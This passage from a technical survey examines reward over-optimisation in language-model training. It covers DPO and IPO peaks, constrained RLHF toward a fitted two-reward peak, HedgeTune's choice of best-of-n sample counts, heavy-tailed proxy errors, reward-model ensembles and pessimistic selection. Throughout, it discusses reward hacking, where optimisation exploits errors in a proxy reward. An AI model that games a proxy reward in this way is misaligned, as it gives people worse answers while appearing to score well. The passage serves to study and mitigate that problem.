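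The peak also depends on where the compared answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared IPO on fixed data with an online version that continually compares new answers from the model being trained. On all four data sets, both versions improved and then declined as KL divergence grew, but the online version reached a higher peak. The models trained on fixed data were better at identifying the preferred answer in a pair but worse at writing answers.

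Nguyen and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a gold reward model as the judge. With β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The win rate of their own DPO variant kept improving or stayed flat over two passes through the data. This variant gives each comparison a weight that depends on how likely the current model is to produce the two answers. The weights shrink as the model moves away from those answers, so training slows almost to a halt, at d ≈ 5.5 in this experiment. Training on fixed comparisons therefore does not always lead to a rise and fall in performance.

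Larger training projects still have to decide when to stop. The report on the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) says that performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference training, and that further training reduced it.

Validation loss, the loss on comparisons held back from training, is a poor guide to that decision. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) call it only a loose proxy for the quality of a model's answers. They instead train several small DPO models on separate parts of the data and favour answers to which all of these models give a high probability. This method did better than ordinary DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

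Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested validation loss as a way to choose the learning rate and β. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of the two. On a scale where 0 is the best combination tested and 1 is the worst, the combination with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average for chat quality. For the smallest model, it was the worst combination tested. At 4 billion parameters, the worst combinations left the model below its starting point.

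They also fitted a quadratic surface to the results for each model size to estimate the best learning rate. But β = 0.01, the lowest value tested, had the best overall score at every size, so the data do not show where performance would start to fall as β decreases. Mahadik and colleagues warn that their fitted estimates summarise which settings were preferred within the grid and are not unconstrained optima. The best settings also changed with the data. For the two largest models, the best of nine shared combinations on one preference data set was the worst on another.

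Short runs on the target model were more useful than settings borrowed from elsewhere. After about 30% of training, the ranking of combinations correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4 billion parameters, the combination leading at that stage also finished first, while the one that was best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished last.

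## The fitted peak of a dialogue model with two rewards

Developers often combine several proxy rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, and each may stop tracking quality at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the best combination of two rewards by fitting a surface to measured results and finding its maximum. They then trained models to reach that point, a step close to a confirmation run.

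### The rewards and the gold score

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read the latest few utterances and wrote the next one. Two proxy rewards compared its reply with the reference reply in the data:

- METEOR, a score for overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing
- an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise

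The usual approach is to add such rewards with fixed weights. But the best weights depend on how long training lasts, because one reward may pass its peak while the other is still useful.

The gold score was an average of six other automatic metrics. Three measured overlap with the reference reply (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2), and three measured the variety and length of the model's replies. The researchers rescaled each metric so that the range they saw in the single-reward runs described below became 0 to 1.

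Moskovitz and colleagues wanted a gold score that would show over-optimisation of both rewards, and say they did not intend it to model human preferences. A rise and fall in this score is therefore not evidence of how often systems with two rewards over-optimise. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether fitting a surface can locate the peak of a known score.

### Optimising one reward at a time

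The researchers first trained models with PPO on METEOR alone or on intent alone, using five random seeds for each reward and no KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, so these two peaks are measured.

The paper marks the peaks with dashed lines on its charts but does not give their values. The axes run from about 0.44 to 0.50 for intent and from 0.18 to 0.23 for METEOR, so each peak lies within a narrow range.

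The gold score also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, on a chart that extends to about 1.75. The paper's appendix defines the divergence for a single token. If the chart uses that definition, 1.75 corresponds to about 35 nats for a 20-token reply and is not directly comparable with the figures for whole answers in other experiments.

### A polynomial of degree 10

To find the best combination, Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the gold score from all ten runs against both rewards and fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10. If degree here means the maximum sum of the two variables' exponents, the surface has 66 coefficients, compared with six for a quadratic.

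By default, they measured the gold score 20 times in each run, which gives 200 points, or about three per coefficient. Points from the same run are also not independent, because each checkpoint continues from the one before.

A flexible polynomial avoids some of the bias of a quadratic, which can have only one stationary point unless it is exactly flat in some direction. But it can produce false peaks, especially near the edge of the data. For example, the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) peaks at 1 when x = 0, but the degree-10 polynomial through 11 equally spaced points on it from x = −1 to x = 1 reaches about 1.92 at x = 0.95, where the true value is 0.04. Fitting more points than coefficients reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

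The researchers guarded against false peaks by hiding the parts of the surface with little data. To find where data was sparse, they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump (here a Gaussian) on each data point and sums the bumps. They hid the surface wherever the estimated density was below 50 per square unit, a rule they describe as "purely heuristic".

The mask serves the same purpose as the leverage limit that Ash and colleagues used, but its effect depends on the width of the bumps, which the paper does not give. Suppose the data form two tight clusters four units apart. If the bumps have a standard deviation of 1, the density halfway between the clusters is 27% of that at either cluster. With a standard deviation of 2, the ratio rises to 107%, so the empty middle appears better covered than the clusters.

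To find the highest remaining point, the researchers tried a standard optimisation program and picked the highest point on the grid they had used to plot the surface. The results were almost identical, so they used the grid. The maximum was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23.

They also repeated the fit with only ten or five measurements per run. The surface kept its basic shape, and its maximum stayed in the upper right of the chart, where both rewards are high. This is weaker support than it seems, because five measurements from each of ten runs give only 50 points, too few to determine 66 coefficients. Many different surfaces fit those points exactly, so the result depends on which one the software chooses. The smaller sets also came from the same ten runs, so the comparison does not show how much the peak would move if someone repeated the training.

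### The area between the runs

The joint maximum differed from both single-reward peaks, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that no individual run had reached it. Only the combination of values was new, since both coordinates are within the ranges on the single-reward charts, although 0.23 is at the top of the METEOR range.

Every run started from the same model and maximised one reward. The METEOR runs therefore covered the area between the two sets only to the extent that training on METEOR also happened to change the intent score, and likewise for the intent runs. An invented example shows why this matters. Let x and y be the gains in the two rewards, and let the gold score be

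$$x - x^2 + y - y^2 + cxy$$

Suppose one run raises x while y stays at zero, and another raises y while x stays at zero. Each run peaks at a gain of 0.5, with a gold score of 0.25. The product xy is zero throughout both runs, so the measurements are the same whatever the value of c. The joint peak, however, depends heavily on c:

| c | Joint peak (x, y) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
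| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 |

Real runs do not follow the axes exactly, so they contain some information about c. If training on one reward also raises the other, the runs cover more of the area between the axes. But the mask shows only that some data lay near the maximum, by its own measure of nearness, not that the data determined the surface's shape there.

Runs trained on both rewards would measure this interaction, as the corner runs did in NIST's chemical experiment. Moskovitz and colleagues did ten such runs to tune the weights for ordinary PPO, but they fitted the surface only to the single-reward runs.

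They attribute the shift in the peak to correlation between the two rewards. That is plausible, but they did not vary the correlation, and the example with c shows that an interaction in the gold score would also move the peak.

Another difficulty is that the surface's axes are scores that result from training. A chemical engineer can set the temperature directly, but a developer has to train a model until it reaches a given pair of scores. Models with the same pair may differ in quality, yet the surface assigns them all the same gold score.

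### Training towards the fitted peak

Moskovitz and colleagues used the coordinates of the maximum as targets. In their main methods, the model stays as close as possible to its starting point while its average rewards meet the targets. They express this with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the constraints:

$$\max_{\text{model}}\;\min_{\mu}\; \left[-KL + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)\right]$$

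Here vᵢ is the model's average score on reward i, θᵢ is the target for that score and μᵢ is the reward's multiplier. The multiplier increases when the score is below the target, so training puts more weight on that reward, and decreases once the score exceeds the target. The weights therefore change throughout training, and nobody has to choose them in advance.

The researchers compared four ways of using the targets with ordinary PPO:

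| Method | Aim of training |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distances from both targets, with fixed weights |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum without exceeding either target, with a limit on KL divergence |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its target |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward equal to its target |

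ξ-PPO keeps each reward's weight between −1 and 1 so that training stays stable, and sets the weight on staying close to the starting model to 2 minus the sum of the reward weights. For example, if intent is below its target with a weight of 0.8 and METEOR is above its target with a weight of −0.3, the weight on staying close is 1.5. The negative weight pushes METEOR back down. μ-PPO has no negative weights, so a reward can drift past its target, as the intent score did.

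### Results at the predicted peak

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved higher gold scores than ordinary PPO, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. All-PPO did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training, since it tries to maximise rewards that its constraints hold down. They ran each method with five seeds. For PPO and PPO-SAT they first chose the best weights from ten trial runs, the same number of runs as they had used to find the targets.

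The final averages appear only on charts. The chart of PPO's ten trial weightings has an axis labelled up to 0.66, and the chart comparing all five methods has one labelled up to 0.70, so the advantage was probably a few hundredths. The paper does print scores for replies to three sample prompts:

| Conversation | METEOR, both methods | Intent, PPO | Intent, ξ-PPO | Gold score, PPO | Gold score, ξ-PPO |
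|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rejected university applicant | 0.23 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| A friend who is late for a film | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| A patient with a sore throat | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the two methods have identical scores on both rewards, but their gold scores differ by 0.05 and 0.06. If the same holds for averages over many replies, a surface with only two axes cannot predict the gold score precisely. But three examples are very few, and it is unclear how the researchers scored single replies. For example, ξ-PPO's answer to the rejected applicant, "What did you do?", has a METEOR score of 0.23 although it shares no words with the reference, "I am really sorry to hear that".

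The trained models seem to have come close to the predicted score, but the paper does not compare the two numerically. The colour scale on a contour chart of the fitted surface is labelled up to 0.68, which is similar to the top of the trained models' range. Even an exact match would not fully confirm the surface, because it was fitted to runs with no KL penalty, whereas ξ-PPO keeps the model close to its starting point, which may itself raise the gold score.

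Changing the targets is a better test of the peak's location. Moskovitz and colleagues trained ξ-PPO with both targets 10% lower (about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR) and with both 10% higher (about 0.53 and 0.25). With the lower targets, the score improved faster at first but finished lower. The higher targets also gave worse results.

The result with higher targets may have been poor because the gold score is lower at those rewards, or because the model could not reach them. In the second case, both reward weights would rise to 1, leaving a weight of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 on the KL term, which keeps the model close to the starting model. The researchers do report that the KL term was ignored in these runs. The comparison is therefore good evidence against setting the targets too high, but weaker evidence about the gold-score surface beyond its peak.

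The researchers also moved both targets together, so the test covered only one direction. A pair with higher intent and lower METEOR might have done better. The joint maximum did give better results than using the two single-reward peaks as a pair of targets, which is the most direct evidence that the surface was useful.

To see whether the advantage lasted, they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but one of its runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its gold score also dropped.

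This instability is a known weakness of the Lagrangian method. The model and the multipliers respond to each other, so both can oscillate. The theory guarantees only that their averages over training converge, and only under conditions that large neural networks do not meet. The final model may therefore be poor even if the average is good. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which describes the Lagrangian method as a standard approach to RLHF with constraints, addresses the convergence of the final model.

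### Searching for the peak during training

Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that needs no fitted surface and instead uses Nelder-Mead, a search algorithm from 1965 that compares measured values without calculating slopes. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle on the chart. It repeatedly takes the pair with the lowest gold score and tests its mirror image on the other side of the triangle. If the new pair scores very well, the algorithm tests a point further in that direction. If the new pair scores badly, it tests one closer in, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

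To test a pair of targets, the researchers continued training the same model with ξ-PPO until it reached them, then measured its gold score. They started the search near the untrained model's scores, because otherwise the algorithm proposed impossible combinations. They limited each attempt to an eighth of the run. If the algorithm proposed a pair within 5% of an earlier one, they reused the earlier measurement.

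The search saved a lot of computation:

| Method | Training runs | Total steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted surface, then ξ-PPO | 10 + 1 | 1,408,000 | about 88–110 |
| Nelder-Mead | 1 | 256,000 | about 20 |

Nelder-Mead can also need fewer gold evaluations than fitting the surface, which took 200. The paper gives no total for Nelder-Mead, but a full run has time for at least eight attempts, and more if the model reaches some targets quickly. If people did the judging, at 780 comparisons per evaluation as in the earlier summary example, 200 evaluations would take 156,000 comparisons and eight would take about 6,200.

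Nelder-Mead also returns a measured peak, because it keeps the best pair it has tested, though that pair's score is subject to the winner's curse. The choice of pair depends on the order of the search, since each test starts from the model that the previous test produced.

Nelder-Mead achieved high gold scores in a single run. Its path broadly followed the fitted surface uphill, which gives some independent support for the surface's shape. One published search ended at a local peak, and another reached the highest peak. The training curves show that a model sometimes passed through a region of high gold scores on its way to the next targets, but the algorithm did not measure it there.

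The researchers warn that only a small range of target pairs was achievable, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair. When they added BLEU as a third reward, Nelder-Mead again beat PPO, with a third of the total training steps. But the six metrics in the gold score include BLEU and the closely related SacreBLEU. Unless the researchers changed the gold score for this test, the models were training directly on part of it, which makes over-optimisation less likely.

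### Reuse with a learned reward model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reused the constrained method as a baseline in 2025, with larger models and a single learned reward, so it did not need a surface. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked in each run, and used the most conservative of these values as the target for ξ-PPO.

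Taking the lowest peak protects against stopping too late, but usually sets the target too low. If the measured peaks are normally distributed across runs, the lowest of five lies on average about 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, which makes little difference if the peak is flat.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Answer lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method compared. Models with the same proxy reward can therefore differ in quality, and holding the proxy reward at its measured peak does not hold the gold reward there. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had changed how ξ-PPO limits its weights, so a more carefully tuned version might have been steadier.

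## Choosing how many samples to draw

The only setting in best-of-n is n, the number of samples. Gao and colleagues found the best n by fitting a parabola. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about the shape of the curve without assuming a particular equation for it, then used the theorem to find the peak from a sample of answers whose true reward is known.

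### At most one turning point

Let u again be an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), which has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at position u, the expected true reward is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one interior extremum, which can be a peak or a trough. It covers any selection method with a single pressure parameter θ and a density p_θ(u) that meets two conditions:

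- for any two settings θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) increases with u
- the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ increases with u

Both conditions mean that more optimisation pressure shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-n meets them because the ratio is proportional to u^(n₂ − n₁) and the derivative is 1/n + log u.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it is false for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 50th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 98th and 99th, and 0 for all others. Then f falls from 0.110 at n = 1 to 0.067 at n = 6, rises to 0.252 at n = 69, and falls again towards zero. The published proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with θ.

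For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if r itself turns at most once as the proxy reward rises. Integrating by parts and then differentiating gives the slope of f:

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n \log(1/u)\,du$$

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r. The weight is greatest at u = e^(−1/n), which is the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. If r rises up to some percentile and falls beyond it, a larger n moves weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once f starts to fall, it cannot rise again.

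Single prompts can easily break this condition. For example, on Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes, the gold reward fell and then recovered as n grew. An average over many prompts is smoother, so it is more likely to meet the condition.

### Four shapes, not one

One turning point at most leaves four possible shapes, which Khalaf and colleagues name as follows.

| Shape | True reward as n grows |
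|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The paper calls its theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and its abstract describes the rise and fall as an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods. The theorem doesn't show that a fall is inevitable, because a curve that rises forever also satisfies it. The curve declines at large n only if the true reward falls at the very top of the proxy's ranking, so a proxy can have large errors elsewhere without causing a decline.

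Khalaf and colleagues determine the curve's shape from the slope of r at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines whether the curve rises or falls at large n, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine how it starts, because the weight at n = 1 is spread over the whole ranking and is zero at the bottom. Whether the first few extra samples help depends mostly on how well the proxy ranks ordinary answers.

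### An example with five answers

An example by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give only five answers, and two proxies score them:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
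| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each proxy's largest overestimate is 0.9. Proxy A makes this error on answer e, which the model gives once in 200 attempts, and proxy B makes it on answer a, which the model gives half the time.

With proxy A, weakening the KL penalty first raises the true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.666, at which point the model mostly gives answer c. As the penalty weakens further, probability moves to answers d and e, and the true reward falls to 0.398 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried. With proxy B, the true reward falls from the start.

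Best-of-n behaves similarly, but its decline with proxy A goes further. Wahi calculated it for every n up to 4,096. Selected values are:

| n | True reward, proxy A | True reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| 4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The size of a proxy's worst error is therefore a poor guide to where the peak is. With both proxies, the true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, yet the curves have different shapes. Proxy B's curve has a peak if the formula is extended to fractional n, but it lies below n = 1.

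Fitting a curve to early measurements with proxy A would also be misleading. The parabola d(α − βd), fitted to the gains at n = 2 and n = 4, bends slightly upwards, so it has no peak. The true reward, however, peaks at n = 8 and is below its starting level by n = 100.

Wahi's third method, a simplified model of prompt editing, can shift the probabilities only in one fixed way and by a limited amount. At its limit, the true reward is still 0.603 with proxy A, because the method cannot concentrate probability on answer e, but it is only 0.042 with proxy B. Limiting optimisation pressure helps against errors on rare answers but not on common ones.

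### How HedgeTune finds the peak

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers and score each one with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u in the set.
3. For a trial value of n, multiply each answer's true reward by (1 + n log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ and add up the results. The sum approximates the slope of f, up to a positive factor.
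4. Search for the n that makes the sum zero, for example by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the solution.
5. Round to a whole number.

The multiplier in step 3 is positive for answers above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative for those below it. At n = 12, the top 8% of answers count in favour of drawing more samples and the rest count against it. The peak is at the value of n where the positive and negative contributions cancel.

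Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The expected true reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80. HedgeTune found the optimal n, which is exactly √156, or about 12.5.

The true reward needed in step 1 is hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration, using a stronger language model as the judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. With that data, a developer could also calculate the expected true reward at every n directly, using the same rank weights as Gao and colleagues, and choose the n that gives the highest value. HedgeTune therefore finds the peak quickly once the true reward has been measured, but it can't predict the peak from proxy rewards alone.

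The set also needs enough answers near the top of the ranking. At n = 1,000, only the top 0.1% of answers count in favour of drawing more samples, which is 10 answers in a set of 10,000. A set of 500 barely covers that part of the ranking, so a solution near n = 1,000 would be an extrapolation.

### Tests of HedgeTune

In the first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They made the proxy by copying those scores and reversing their order among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries. The true reward of best-of-n then rose and fell as n increased to 1,000, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Because the researchers built the decline into the proxy, the experiment tests whether HedgeTune can find a peak, not how often real reward models produce one.

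HedgeTune also tunes soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune sets λ to the value at which true reward and proxy percentile are no longer correlated among the selected answers. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

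The second experiment used proxies that had learned their errors from data. The researchers trained reward models with 44 million parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. They used four amounts of data, each with and without 25% of the labels flipped, and four random seeds for each combination. The researchers scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, so n could not exceed 12,600.

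Some curves rose and then fell as n increased. Others fell from the start, so the best choice for them is n = 1. A few fell or stayed flat and then turned up at large n. Near the upper limit of n, each curve depends on only a few answers per prompt, so a small late rise could be noise. If the rises are real, a measured decline doesn't guarantee that quality will keep falling. When a curve had a peak, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached that peak and then stayed almost level as n increased.

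### Rare but enormous errors

A peak is especially hard to predict when the errors that cause it are rare. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches the true reward for all but one answer in 1,000. Suppose also that it gives those misscored answers an enormous score whatever their quality. Best-of-n then returns a misscored answer whenever the sample contains one.

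| n | True reward with an exact proxy | True reward with one huge error per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

At n = 10,000, the proxy reward is very large, but the true reward has returned to its starting value. A calibration set of 500 answers would have a 61% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case HedgeTune would find no peak.

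This is a crude version of the heavy-tailed errors described earlier. Kwa and colleagues define an error as heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Their proof that strong selection then gains nothing also assumes that the error is independent of quality and that its tail is sufficiently regular and much heavier than that of the true reward.

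Suppose an answer needs a proxy reward of 100 to be selected, and the chance that the proxy's error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x³. An answer with a true reward of 1 needs an error of at least 99, which is only about 3% more likely than the error of at least 100 needed by an answer with a true reward of 0. Quality therefore has almost no influence on which answers are selected. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the extra point of true reward would make selection about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

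Limiting KL divergence helps when errors are bounded, though not when they are heavy-tailed. If every error lies within a range of width M, Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that moving D nats from the starting model can raise the average overestimate by at most M√(D/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of M. At two nats, or about 19 samples, it reaches M and is no longer useful, because the increase could never exceed M anyway.

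A developer can bound the proxy reward by passing it through a function that flattens out at high values. This can prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the scores. A strictly increasing function makes no difference to best-of-n, because the ranking of the samples stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme scores that ordinary sampling would miss by running an automated search for text that scores highly under the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under the starting model was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the starting model by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average proxy reward. This is a poor exploit, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts and could have missed better ones.

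If reward models have light tails, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the true reward is again standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. It has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet under very strong selection, almost all the selected answers are mediocre with large positive errors, so the true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers.

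### Combining several reward models

Choosing n well only avoids the decline. A better proxy might remove it, and the simplest way to improve one is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, tested three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation
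- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation

If at least one reward model doesn't overrate an answer, the lowest score won't be too high, but a single extreme score can still raise the mean.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. They tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and spent about 700 GPU-hours generating and scoring answers. In the main experiment, with 44-million-parameter reward models, gold reward did not decline under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimisation. It did decline under mean optimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model with those noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher with clean labels.

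In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty strength of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But two reward models built on different language models disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

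Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the reward models' scores on a common scale before combining them, because the lowest or median score means little if each model has its own zero point for every prompt. They added a small penalty during training that keeps the average of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members were built on different language models did better than those whose members shared one. But optimisation still exploited biases that all five members shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long, and dialogue models overused formulaic answer formats.

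Coste and colleagues' ensembles showed no decline, even though all their members shared one pretrained model, a design that Eisenstein and colleagues found to be weaker. Part of the difference may be that Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model as their standard, so their experiment could not reveal errors that the gold model shared with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, but they tested best-of-n only up to n = 32 for dialogue and 64 for summaries, or 2.5 and 3.2 nats. Their evidence that the problem persists is that faults recurred in the outputs; they did not locate a peak.

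The errors that remain in an ensemble determine whether it removes the peak or only moves it. In the earlier mathematics example, one solution in 100 was correct and one in 10,000 fooled the verifier, which put the peak at about 460 samples. If an ensemble catches 90% of the misleading solutions, the peak moves only to about 690 samples, but the success rate falls much more slowly after it, and at 3,200 samples it is 97% instead of 73%. If only one solution in 10 million fooled every member, the loss at 12,500 samples would be about 0.1%, too small to see in most experiments. Finding no decline up to n = 12,500 is therefore useful to a developer who will never draw more samples, but it doesn't prove that there is no peak.

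Running an ensemble of five also takes about five times as much compute as running one model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as giving one shared network several output layers, or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. These designs share more of the network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this makes shared errors more likely.

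### A selection rule with a limit on pressure

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, kept a single imperfect reward model and changed the selection rule instead. They first bounded how far best-of-n can fall short of a target policy, meaning an ideal way of answering:

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

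Here R_max is the highest possible reward, and ε is the root mean square error of the proxy on the starting model's answers. C measures how rarely the starting model gives the target's answers. If the target always gives a correct answer and one in 10 of the starting model's answers is correct, C can be 10. The symbol ≲ means the bound leaves out a constant factor.

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before, so it can concentrate on answers the proxy overrates. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm and set R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 160 samples, where it equals 0.19. It rises to 0.33 at 1,000 samples and 1.0 at 10,000.

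The bound on the shortfall can rise without quality falling. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall does grow with √n, so the bound cannot be much improved for best-of-n in general, though a particular reward model may do much better than the bound.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

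where π_ref is the starting model, r̂ is the proxy reward and β sets the degree of caution. The algorithm draws n answers and uses them to find the cut-off λ that makes the probabilities sum to one. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its distance above λ, returning the first one accepted.

Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, so the rule never accepts an answer from the bottom 80%, and the best answer becomes only 10 times as likely as before. This limit stays the same however many samples the developer draws, whereas in best-of-n the limit is n.

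The rule works well on Wahi's five answers with proxy A. As n grows without limit, its true reward approaches a value that depends on β:

| β | True reward at very large n, proxy A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 |

At β = 0.05, the true reward is higher than best-of-n's peak of 0.68, and drawing more samples does not erase the gain. But the true reward now peaks at a particular value of β, which the developer still has to find. With proxy B, the true reward at β = 0.05 is 0.11, well below its starting value of 0.31, because caution about rare answers doesn't correct an error on the most common one.

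Huang and colleagues prove that with the best β, the rule's shortfall is at most ε√C (0.03 in the example above), again up to a constant factor. No method that uses only samples and proxy scores can do better in general. The best β depends on ε and C, which a developer may not know. Huang and colleagues say that performance does not degrade as n grows, but they clarify in a footnote that if the rule starts out better than its guarantee, its performance may decline as n increases, though not below the guaranteed level.

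They tested best-of-n and the pessimistic rule up to n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, by resampling from 20,000 answers to each problem. The table shows the change in the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, relative to drawing a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
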